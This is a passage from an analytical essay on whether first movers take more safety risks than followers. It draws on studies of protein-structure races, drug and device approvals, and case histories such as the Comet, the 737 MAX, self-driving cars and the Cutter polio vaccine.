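*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) identifies 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which both teams had deposited their structures before either became public. The losers therefore couldn't have learned from the winners' published structures, which removes one of the main difficulties in comparing first movers with followers.

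The winners' average resolution was 2.315 ångströms and the losers' was 2.328 (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). On the test against set-aside data, winners averaged 0.243 and losers 0.245. Lower is better on both measures, so the winners did slightly better, but neither difference is statistically significant. These results don't suggest that the more careless team tended to win.

In Hill and Stein's formal model, too, the winner is no more careless than the loser. Two equally capable scientists face the same pressure and choose the same working time, so the one who started earlier wins. Both do worse work than they would alone.

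However, the comparison covers only close races. It excludes any race in which one team rushed so much that it published before its rival had deposited anything, and an unusually careless winner seems most likely in those races. The order of publication also depends partly on how long journals take to review a paper, so some teams won by luck after finishing their work.

Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists who lost the race before they had deposited a structure. Those who carried on took over a year longer than teams beaten at the last moment. They tended to add further structures to their papers, and more of them used a technique that starts from the solved structure of a similar protein. Many had been racing until a rival beat them, though they might look like patient followers. Losing gave them a reason to take longer and a published result to build on.

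### Who repairs hurried work

Scientists often return to a protein that someone else solved badly. Hill and Stein found that the best version of each structure eventually deposited made up, overall, for about three quarters of the lost quality. But the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version took 4.1 years.

The delay matters more for some purposes than others. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, and having it early is useful. But designing a drug around a protein usually requires a resolution of 2.5 ångströms or better, and about 35% of the structures from scientists outside the genomics groups don't meet that standard.

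Repair is also expensive because it usually means growing a new crystal and starting again. Suppose a careful structure takes a year and a hurried one six months. If a second team later has to produce the careful version, the two teams spend 18 months on a job that one could have done in 12. Hill and Stein estimate that such repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The range is wide because it's hard to tell which repeats were repairs. The estimate also counts all of this work as a result of racing, though scientists would surely have improved some structures anyway.

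The hurried team keeps the credit for the discovery while others have to correct its mistakes, so part of the harm from its haste is an externality. This is a mild case, though, because a bad protein structure stays in the archive only until a better one arrives, whereas people injured by a bad product may never recover.

Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented many of these races. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let that team finish without competing. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

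### What it costs to come second

The loser of a scientific race still gets much of the credit, although economists often assume that the winner takes it all. Hill and Stein found that the losing team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner's over five years, or 44% of the pair's total. Losing lowered a team's 88% chance of publishing by less than three percentage points, and its 32% chance of appearing in one of the ten leading journals by about six points.

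Losing also affected later work, with the losers' other papers receiving 17% fewer citations than the winners' over the next five years. The gap was 32% for scientists early in their careers, so they have more reason to fear being beaten.

A short delay seems to have little effect on citations. Losers whose structures became public within a month of the winner's received just as many citations, while those eight months behind received about half as many. Some of this gap may be because weaker projects took longer to publish. Reputation also affected citations. A well-known team that beat a lesser-known one received 66% of their combined citations, while a lesser-known team that beat a well-known one received only 47%, less than the team it had beaten.

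Scientists expect losing to be much worse than this. Hill and Stein asked 915 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a rival had beaten them with a paper in the journal *Science*. The table compares their answers with results from the most similar races in the archive.

| | Similar races in the archive | What scientists expected |
|---|---|---|
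| Chance that a rival publishes first, once the project is finished | 8% | 27% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 98% | 66% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 13% | 59% |

The researchers count only races over very similar proteins, but scientists may also feel beaten by a paper that just overlaps with theirs. That could explain much of the first row, but it can hardly explain the other two. Only one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and those most worried about rivals may have been more likely to reply.

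If these beliefs are typical, some of the haste comes from overestimating the reward for being first. Judging by their answers, the scientists expect the winner to get about 71% of the citations, but winners of similar races get about 53%. In Choi and colleagues' model of product launches, a difference of about that size determined whether both companies waited or both rushed.

A developer can therefore judge the danger correctly and still take too much risk, because it overrates what it will gain by being first. This mistake should be relatively easy to correct. Hill and Stein suggest that better information about what happens to losers might calm scientists' fears. Better information would not help where the prize really is large.

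### The pioneers that disappeared

Businesses can also overestimate the benefits of being first, and for a long time research encouraged them to. Studies of established companies found that market pioneers, the first to sell a new kind of product, kept larger market shares than later entrants. But *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) found that 47% of pioneers failed.

Earlier studies had missed many of those failures. Some of their data covered only surviving businesses, and some came from asking people in the industry who had been first. Those people could easily name a successful company when the real pioneer was long gone. Golder and Tellis instead used records from when each market began.

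Suppose 100 companies each pioneer a different market, 53 survive, and the survivors hold an average of 20% of their markets. A study of only the survivors would put the average pioneer's share at 20%, but counting the 47 failures as zero lowers it to 10.6%.

A survival rate of 53% shows that going first is risky. Many followers fail too, though, so we can't tell whether following is safer without knowing how many of them survived over the same period.

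The answer also depends on how the market is defined. Golder and Tellis classed Xerox as a follower in copiers because other companies had sold copying machines before it. Someone who considers plain-paper copiers a separate market could call Xerox the pioneer, which would move one of the most successful followers into the first-mover group.

*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examines 36 product categories and finds that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants gained most from newer technology. In the 12 categories with data on what buyers wanted, pioneers did better where buyers cared more about variety and worse where they cared more about quality.

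This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that buyers who care about quality make a hasty launch less profitable. But 12 categories is a small sample, and quality is different from safety, which buyers often can't judge.

### The first chatbot and the highest revenue

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public before Anthropic released its rival chatbot, Claude, but has since lost its lead in sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing reported by Fortune (November 2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, put OpenAI's at about $10 billion.

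The revenue gap is smaller than it looks, because the companies count sales through partners differently. When a cloud provider sells access to their models, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and OpenAI does not.

The change was also recent. In 2025, more than two years after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI was still well ahead, and someone making the comparison then might have concluded that going first is an advantage.

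These reports suggest that launching the first hugely popular chatbot didn't give OpenAI a lasting lead in reported revenue. They don't show that OpenAI gained nothing by being early, because nobody knows how much it would have earned if a rival had gone first. A lead in revenue also may not mean a lead in profit. The problem with Xerox applies here too, since a follower in chatbots may have been early with another product that now brings in much of its money.

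The figures also don't show that Anthropic gained from its caution. It may have caught up by making better products, releasing later models faster, or choosing more profitable customers, and we can't tell which from total revenue. A company deciding when to launch its next model will also care more about what it expects to gain this time than about who won in 2022. If it believes, rightly or wrongly, that a few weeks' lead will win customers for years, it has a reason to cut testing short.

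## Whether the first new drugs and medical devices are less safe

Medicine has the best large records for comparing first movers with followers. Regulators date every approval, pharmacologists can usually tell which drug was the first to work in a particular way, and health authorities collect reports of harm for years after a launch. In *A year in pharmacology*, Kayki-Mutlu, Aksoyalp and colleagues (2022) classified the 50 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in 2021. One was the first drug for its condition, 21 were "first in class", meaning they used a new biological mechanism, and 28 used the same mechanism as an earlier drug.

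Drug companies must convince a regulator with clinical trials before they can launch a drug, a requirement that the US Congress tightened after the thalidomide disaster. The evidence from medicine therefore shows how first movers perform when a regulator enforces a minimum of caution, and they might do worse without it.

Even a careful company can miss a rare harm. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 5,000. If 1,000 people take it in a trial, there is an 82% chance that none of them will develop liver failure, but if a million people take it after approval, about 200 will. Rare harms are easier to miss in first-in-class drugs than in their successors,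 because doctors can't learn from a similar drug what to look for.

### First-in-class drugs and their successors

*How Safe and Innovative Are First-in-Class Drugs Approved by Health Canada* (Lexchin, 2016) compared 98 first-in-class drugs and 194 other drugs approved in Canada between 1997 and 2012. By the end of 2012, 33 of the first-in-class drugs (34%) had received a serious safety warning or left the market for safety reasons, versus 49 of the others (25%).

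Lexchin concluded that the two groups were equally safe because the difference between them was not statistically significant, but the data are too limited to show that. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve, so the result is weak evidence of a real difference. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that the true gap could be anywhere from 3 percentage points in favour of the first-in-class drugs to 20 points against them.

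The gap is much wider for biological medicines, which are made with living cells and include antibodies. The United States and the European Union approved 174 of them between 1995 and mid-2007, and regulators took safety actions on the first in each class at about four times the rate for later ones. Because the sample is small, the true ratio could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 9.5.

Two other comparisons group drugs by how much they improved on existing treatments. This differs slightly from grouping them by which came first, since the second drug in a class can be a bigger advance than the first. One comparison is from Lexchin (2014), *Postmarket safety in Canada*, and the other covers 279 new drugs in the European Union.

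| Drugs compared | Measure of harm | First or most innovative | Later or less innovative | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, first in class against others | Share with a serious warning or withdrawal | 34% | 25% | No |
| Canada, significant advances against others | Estimated chance of a serious warning or withdrawal | 40% | 34% | No |
| European Union, important innovations against non-innovative drugs | Share with a serious safety issue | 25% | 14% | Not after adjustment |
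| Biological medicines, first in class against later ones | First safety actions per 1,000 months on the market | 12.0 | 2.9 | Yes |

All four comparisons suggest that first drugs run into more safety problems after approval. The two Canadian comparisons probably share many of the same drugs, so together they provide less evidence than two independent studies would. Still, it seems more likely than not that first drugs do have more of these problems, and that the difference is modest outside biological medicines.

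### What a new warning counts

These comparisons mostly count warnings that regulators issued after approval. A new warning shows that a drug had risks people didn't expect, but not that it was more dangerous.

Suppose every drug in a new class damages the liver of one patient in 10,000. The first goes on sale without a warning, and the regulator adds one three years later. The second goes on sale in the fourth year with the same warning on its label. The records will show a safety event for the first drug and none for the second, although the two are equally toxic. Patients who took the first drug before the warning were still worse off, because nobody was checking their livers, but the second drug's maker would have done no better in the first maker's place.

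Counting warnings also gives little idea of how many people a drug hurt, as Lexchin acknowledges. In his sample, five first-in-class drugs (5%) and six followers (3%) left the market for safety reasons, but these are too few to draw a conclusion from. The followers included Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks and may have killed tens of thousands of Americans. A comparison weighted by deaths could easily give the opposite result from one that counts warnings.

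The economist Mary Olson counted adverse reactions instead. In *Are novel drugs more risky for patients than less novel drugs?* (2004), she found that novel drugs, those the FDA gave priority review, posed a greater risk of serious reactions than standard drugs from the same period. Her measure is closer to harm, but it depends on doctors and patients sending in reports. Lasser, Allen and colleagues, in *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (2002), cite an estimate that the FDA's voluntary system receives reports of fewer than 10% of adverse reactions. If doctors watch an unfamiliar drug more closely and report a larger share of its problems, novel drugs will look riskier than they are.

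Olson's later work suggests that followers benefit from other people's experience. Companies often launch a drug abroad before the FDA approves it. Olson (2013), in *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004 and found that those with a longer history in foreign markets caused fewer problems in the United States. The product was the same in both places, so Americans who got it later were probably safer because doctors elsewhere had already learned something about its risks.

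### Sicker patients and more dangerous diseases

A first drug may also do more harm because the people who take it have no other treatment and are often very ill. They may reasonably accept a drug that would be far too dangerous to take for a headache.

Cancer drugs and drugs that act on the immune system made up 36% of Lexchin's first-in-class group but only 18% of the others, and these drugs get many warnings whoever makes them. Within this category, 46% of first-in-class drugs and 34% of the others had a serious warning or withdrawal. Outside it, the figures were 27% and 23%. A crude adjustment for this difference shrinks the overall gap from about eight percentage points to about six, so the mix of diseases explains part of the gap but probably not all of it.

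In *The risk we bear* (2008), Olson also adjusted for how many people used each drug, what conditions they had, and their age and sex. Among drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, serious reactions were still more common with novel ones. This makes it less likely that the difference arose only because sicker patients took the novel drugs, though a broad category such as "heart disease" can hide large differences in how ill people are.

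*Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018, found in a simple comparison that drugs with priority review had more serious safety events. When the researchers considered all the approval factors together, only the need for long-term use and a boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) at launch independently predicted those events. Drugs with priority review seem to have had more safety events partly because they were risky for other reasons.

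### Reviews that ran up against a deadline

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay the FDA fees, and in return the agency aims to decide on priority drugs within six months and, since 1997, on most others within ten. First-in-class drugs often get priority review. In Canada, which has a similar system, 42% of the first-in-class drugs in Lexchin's study had a priority review, against 17% of the others. A hurried review could therefore make first-in-class drugs look less safe even if their makers were as careful as other companies.

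In a 2008 article that FDA officials disputed, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn linked drug approvals just before an FDA deadline to later safety problems. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) used data from a longer period and found that approvals piled up just before deadlines, and that these drugs had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers who are short of time skimp on the last stage of their work, which includes deciding what the label should warn about and how to manage known risks.

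Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli challenged this analysis too, in *Time Enough for Safety*. But a separate team, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), has since found the same pattern in more recent drugs, in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*. They followed all 222 new drugs the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years, and counted 123 safety events affecting 71 of the drugs (32%). Half of the affected drugs had their first event more than four years after approval. Drugs approved close to the deadline had safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs.

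Downing and colleagues also found that drugs the FDA approved in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events of drugs that took longer. If haste alone explained the safety problems, the fastest approvals should have had the highest rate. The FDA probably approves drugs quickly when the evidence is clear, and debates the doubtful ones until the last week before the deadline. Some of the harm from last-minute approvals may therefore come from the drugs themselves rather than the deadline.

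This also seems to conflict with Olson's 2008 paper, which found a trade-off between review speed and safety. Both results can be right, because Olson studied earlier drugs and counted patients' reactions, while Downing and colleagues counted FDA actions.

A cleaner test would use deadlines unrelated to the particular drug, such as the end of the year. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued almost 19% of their drug approvals in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. These drugs went on to have more adverse effects, including more deaths, and the problem was worst for those that regulators had rushed most. The economists think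 officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates. Difficult cases might also get left until the end of the year, but there is much less reason for a hard scientific argument to end at a holiday than at a legal deadline, so this is better evidence that hurrying itself does harm.

Regulators sometimes deliberately accept less evidence. Accelerated approval lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on early signs of benefit, with further trials to follow. Downing and colleagues found that such drugs had 2.2 times the rate of safety events of other drugs. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs that took this route between 2011 and 2020 later had a safety action, though most of these actions were ordinary additions to the label. Only six drugs got a new boxed warning and two left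 the market for safety reasons, a risk that someone dying of cancer may think worth taking.

### Whether the companies were careless

None of these studies can show that the first company was more careless than the second. They measure what happened to the drug and how long the regulator took, but not what the company did in the years before it applied for approval, when it chose how many patients to enrol, how long to follow them and whether to investigate an odd blood test result.

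Downing and colleagues did not list first-in-class status among the factors they examined. The deadline studies concern haste by officials, which can affect a follower's drug as well as a pioneer's. Olson's 2008 analysis comes closest to separating the causes because it includes novelty, patients' conditions and review speed together, and both novelty and speed remain linked to harm. The remaining link between novelty and harm could still be due to an unfamiliar mechanism or a careless company.

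I would look for the answer in the applications, but that would take a team. They would need to find pairs of companies developing the same kind of drug at the same time, compare the trials each had run by a given date, and check how each responded to early signs of trouble. Without such a comparison, an unfamiliar mechanism is the simpler explanation. It fits the large gap for biological medicines, whose later problems were mostly infections and other effects connected with the immune system, which the drugs were designed to alter.

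### Medical devices, where pioneers wait longer

A regulator can also change how much a company gains by going first. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) studied 847 approvals of high-risk medical devices, such as heart implants, in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007. These devices need the FDA's most demanding kind of approval. The first company in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later entrants. Earlier research on drugs had found that regulators approved early movers faster.

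Those figures imply a wait of about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. If a rival applies a year after the pioneer, the pioneer's lead shrinks from 12 months to less than five. Stern estimates that the pioneer's extra wait costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market. According to an article from the Smith School of Business, it also uses up 16 to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself.

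Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that the delay for pioneers came mostly from uncertainty about the approval process. For the first device of its kind, the FDA has to work out which tests to ask for and how to judge the results. The next applicant can follow the same path, so the pioneer's effort also helps its competitors.

This makes following more attractive and changes who goes first. Companies short of money were between 25 and 52% less common among pioneers than among followers. Large companies may have more to lose from an accident, so this change could make first movers more careful on average. It could also keep out a small company with a safer design. Stern's study doesn't compare how safe the devices were, so we can't tell from it which happened. In a discussion hosted by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, Stern stressed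 that the project made no judgment about how much safety to trade for speed.

A regulator's delay is useful when it is spent on required testing. In the model by Choi and colleagues, fear of losing the market could lead two companies to skip even a perfect test, leaving both worse off. When a regulator requires both to run the test, even the companies benefit. Seven months of confusion about paperwork bring no such benefit. If the FDA published its requirements for a new kind of device sooner, pioneers could avoid much of the wait while still running every test.

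More regulation doesn't always mean more safety, either. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) compared types of device for which the FDA had loosened its rules with types for which it hadn't. Loosening the rules led to more and better new technology, particularly from small and inexperienced companies, and a Cato Institute summary of the research reports evidence that it can also improve safety. But the FDA presumably loosens its rules for devices it already understands fairly well, so the results are much stronger evidence for lighter rules on later devices of a type than on the first.

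### What slower approval costs

Patients can also die waiting for a drug that works. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, tried to weigh this against the harm from unsafe drugs. They estimated that faster reviews under the 1992 law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life and caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

Philipson and colleagues meant the second number to favor critics of the law. They blamed the law for every later withdrawal of a drug submitted under it, and assumed that no patient had benefited from any of those drugs. The first number is less certain than it sounds, because they didn't count patients who lived longer. They calculated the money value of getting drugs to market sooner and converted it into years of life. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, the version published in 2008, puts the total gain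 at $14 billion to $31 billion, of which $7 billion to $11 billion went to the drug companies.

The main objection to the cost-benefit study is that it undercounted the harm. Philipson and colleagues relied on voluntary reports to the FDA, which listed 1,349 deaths from Vioxx. Researchers who used records from a large Californian health plan to compare patients on Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44% were fatal, as one critic of the study assumes, Vioxx killed at least 38,720 people. At 16.2 years of life lost per death, the figure Philipson and colleagues used, that is about 627,000 years lost to a single drug, twice their highest estimate of the law's total gain.

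This doesn't prove that faster review did more harm than good. An FDA official complained that the death estimate came from a mathematical model with a number of assumptions, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx under the old system too. To cancel out the gains, faster review would have to be responsible for 29 to 49% of the harm in that lower estimate. Its share was probably smaller if it only brought the launch forward by a few months, but close to 100% if a longer review would have caught the problem. Whether the calculation shows a net benefit or a net harm therefore depends on a guess about what a longer review of Vioxx would have found.

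Delaying the fifth drug in a class by a year does patients little harm when the other four work, while delaying the first may leave them with nothing. Accepting more risk from a first drug can therefore be justified rather than reckless. But being first in class doesn't reliably mean that a drug helps patients much. The expert reviewers on whom Lexchin relied rated only 16 of his 98 first-in-class drugs as real therapeutic advances, though that is a higher share than the followers' 9 out of 194. The other 82 first-in-class drugs had a new mechanism and unfamiliar risks, with no large benefit to offset them.

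## Who went first, and how carefully, in five technologies

Accident investigators, unlike researchers who work from drug statistics, can often find out what a developer knew before a launch, because they question engineers and read internal records. Their findings make it possible to compare early and late developers of jet airliners, short-haul jets, self-driving cars, polio vaccine and gene-edited babies.

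### The Comet and metal fatigue

On 2 May 1952, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) began the first scheduled passenger service by jet airliner, using the de Havilland Comet. The Comet was designed to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the time, and its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure than usual. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights, made dozens of checks and changes, and resumed them on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

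The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) attributed the Elba crash to metal fatigue, the cracking of metal under repeated loads that it could easily bear once. Each flight stretched the cabin's skin and then let it relax, until the skin tore near a window in the roof. The minister told Parliament that the court could give no definite answer about the Naples crash because the wreckage lay too deep to salvage (Hansard, 1955).

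De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure, though British rules required only one and a third times. The company's engineers believed that a cabin that survived such a test would never fail from fatigue, and the regulator agreed. After the Comet entered service, experts began to doubt this, so de Havilland repeatedly pressurised a section of cabin. The section cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles, but the company expected an aircraft to make only about 10,000 flights in its life.

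The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 pressurised flights and the Naples aircraft 900. To find out why they failed so early, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a complete Comet in a tank of water and pumped the cabin pressure up and down. The cabin burst after a total of 3,060 real and simulated flights.

De Havilland's test had misled the company because it was done on a section already tested to twice the working pressure. That overload had permanently stretched the metal at the window corners, so normal pressure strained them less afterwards. No Comet in service had been overloaded this way, so the test section was tougher than all of them. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, calls the reuse "the significant misstep". In 1956 British regulators began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not been used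 for strength tests.

The court found no negligence by anyone, and nobody at the inquiry had suggested that any party wilfully took unnecessary risks. But engineers had studied fatigue for about a century and were already testing aircraft wings for it. De Havilland's chief structural engineer also knew that the earlier overload might have lengthened the test section's life, but he thought 18,000 cycles left plenty of room for error.

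His confidence had some basis. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, when the metal is highly stressed, one cabin can last at least nine times as long as another built to the same design. Even if de Havilland had happened to test the strongest cabin in a nine-to-one range, the weakest would have lasted 2,000 flights, more than either lost aircraft completed. The launch therefore looks like an honest error, though a stricter court might have called the reuse of the test section negligent.

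The Comet's return to service in March 1954 is harder to defend. Everyone involved knew that a Comet had broken up in good weather and nobody knew why. A committee from BOAC, de Havilland and the regulator had listed the causes it could imagine and ordered changes to deal with them. It thought fire was the most likely cause, and it worried about fatigue mainly in the wings. The Air Safety Board then advised the minister that, although no cause had been found, "everything humanly possible has been done".

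That wasn't true, since the navy was still raising wreckage and nobody had tested a complete cabin for fatigue. The Royal Aircraft Establishment's director ordered that test ten days after the Naples crash, and it began in early June. If somebody had ordered it in January, it might have revealed the fault that spring. The officials had no particular reason to suspect the cabin, so ordering the test then was harder than it looks in hindsight. But they exposed passengers to a danger they knew about and could not measure, which is closer to recklessness than anything de Havilland did before the launch.

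Boeing's 707 followed in October 1958. According to the FAA, Boeing gave it a "fail-safe" structure, in which other parts take the load if one cracks and barriers stop the crack from spreading. De Havilland had instead relied on retiring or repairing parts before they wore out, which works only if the estimate of their life is right. A letter in *Readers letters*, published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, dates the first flight of the 707 family to July 1954. The Comet hearings didn't open until that October, so Boeing may have chosen its approach before it could learn from them. But it then had four years to learn from the Comet before the 707 carried airline passengers, and we can't tell how much of the 707's better start came from greater care.

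### The 737 MAX, a follower in a hurry

Airbus moved first in the contest over more efficient short-haul jets. In December 2010 it launched the A320neo, an existing aircraft with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15% less fuel. The following month the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737 and would probably build a new aircraft instead. Then American Airlines, which had bought only Boeings for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had dropped the new design and announced the 737 MAX. An industry analyst estimated that new engines would cost about $3 billion and a new aircraft $10 billion.

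*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the larger engines made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had a sensor on each side to measure the angle of its nose to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one of them at a time.

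The MAX entered service in May 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times, until the pilots lost control and all 189 people on board died. MCAS had also pushed that aircraft's nose down the day before, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out how to switch the system off. In March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight in much the same way, killing 157.

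Boeing had received much more specific warnings than de Havilland. During development, one engineer questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, and others raised concerns about the effects of false sensor data and repeated activation. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing did not report the simulator result to the FAA or the airlines, though no rule required it to.

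The company also did not tell most pilots that MCAS existed. One of its main aims for the MAX was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, so it had a commercial reason to play down anything new about how the aircraft flew.

"Reckless" seems a fair word for Boeing as a company, which had the warnings and the test result, though it may not fit everyone who approved MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that the MAX's chief project engineer approved the system without fully understanding it, so he may not have seen the danger his colleagues had described. One political party led the committee's investigation, but much of the evidence consists of Boeing's own emails and test records.

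Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the aircraft had met the regulations, and the FAA reached the same conclusion in a review drafted between the two crashes. Meeting the rules is a weak defence here, because Boeing employees did much of the certification on the FAA's behalf. One of them raised concerns about MCAS within the company in 2016 but did not report them to the FAA.

As with the Comet, the second crash is harder to excuse than the first. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Officials knew what had to be fixed, unlike those of 1954, who didn't know what was wrong with the Comet. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

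Airbus, the first mover, had no comparable disaster. *What Are The World's Safest Aircraft?* (Thomas, 2024) reports that the A320neo family's only fatal accidents up to 2023 were two collisions with vehicles on the ground. But Airbus had an easier job. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits so low that Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher, which created the need for MCAS.

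Being behind may not fully explain Boeing's conduct either. Its 787 reached airlines several years before the competing Airbus A350, yet regulators grounded the 787 in January 2013 after battery fires. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the fires partly to flawed safety assumptions by Boeing and poor oversight by the FAA, failings much like those later found with the MAX.

### Self-driving cars

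In 2009 Google began the self-driving car project that became Waymo, and Uber started its own in 2015. By early 2018 Uber was far behind. *The New York Times* reported that Uber's test cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the human driver, while Waymo reported almost 5,600 miles in California. The companies counted interventions differently, but that difference can hardly explain such a large gap.

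Uber was the laggard, but by one reasonable definition it was also the first mover, because it offered rides to the public before Waymo did. Its rides began in Pittsburgh in September 2016, with employees at the wheel, and Waymo began a similar trial near Phoenix the following April. In October 2020, Waymo became the first to open a driverless service to the general public.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The NTSB reported the following year that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crosswalks. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it wouldn't interfere with Uber's own system, and had recently cut the number of employees in each car from two to one.

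The NTSB found that the immediate cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and traced both failures to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber knew that people stop paying attention when a machine does most of the work, which was one reason for having a second employee in the car. Removing that employee without an effective substitute looks like disregarding a known risk, although the NTSB didn't use the word "reckless".

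Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was also trying to catch up with Waymo. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A human driving the Cruise car might also have hit her, but would probably have realised that she was under it.

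California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because the company had not properly told officials about the dragging. Lawyers hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that the company had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. There is therefore stronger evidence that Cruise was dishonest after the crash than that it had been reckless beforehand.

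A 2025 study by Waymo researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than expected of human drivers on similar roads, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The company has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to the US road-safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of the data.

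A good average safety record can hide particular faults. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The next month, one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle and that its car braked to about 6 miles per hour before the impact.

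Later entrants are harder to judge. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and started removing the employee from some cars in January 2026. By then it had reported about a dozen crashes, most of them minor. Amazon's Zoox opened its service in Las Vegas in September 2025. On the benchmark Waymo's researchers used, human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every four million miles. A newcomer that has driven one million miles would therefore probably have had no such crash, even if it drove no better than people do.

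### Polio vaccine, where five companies started together

On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a huge trial, and the US government licensed five companies to sell it the same day. The companies made the vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde, but some batches from one of them, Cutter Laboratories of California, still contained live virus. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received Cutter's vaccine. The contaminated batches caused about 40,000 mild cases of polio, paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Many of those paralysed had never had the vaccine but caught the virus from someone who had.

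The companies started together, so the order of entry can't explain why Cutter's vaccine did so much more harm than the others. (Investigators also linked a smaller number of cases to Wyeth's vaccine.) Cutter filtered the virus less thoroughly before treating it and stored it for longer, which let clumps form that shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. Experience may also have mattered, since Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis had practised large-scale production under much closer supervision when they made the vaccine for the 1954 trial.

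Cutter had some warning, because its own tests had found live virus in about a third of its batches. It threw those batches away and sold the ones that passed. This was reasonable only if the tests could detect small amounts of virus, and they could not. Cutter's repeated failures to kill the virus were good reason to doubt its process, but it didn't tell the government about them.

The government's precautions were also weak. During the trial, three laboratories had tested each batch, but after licensing, officials relied mostly on paperwork from the manufacturers, who did not have to report failed batches. In 1954 Bernice Eddy, a scientist at the National Institutes of Health, found live virus in samples from Cutter and warned her superiors, who did not act. The government suspended the whole vaccination programme in May 1955 and tightened the rules on filtering and testing before resuming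 it.

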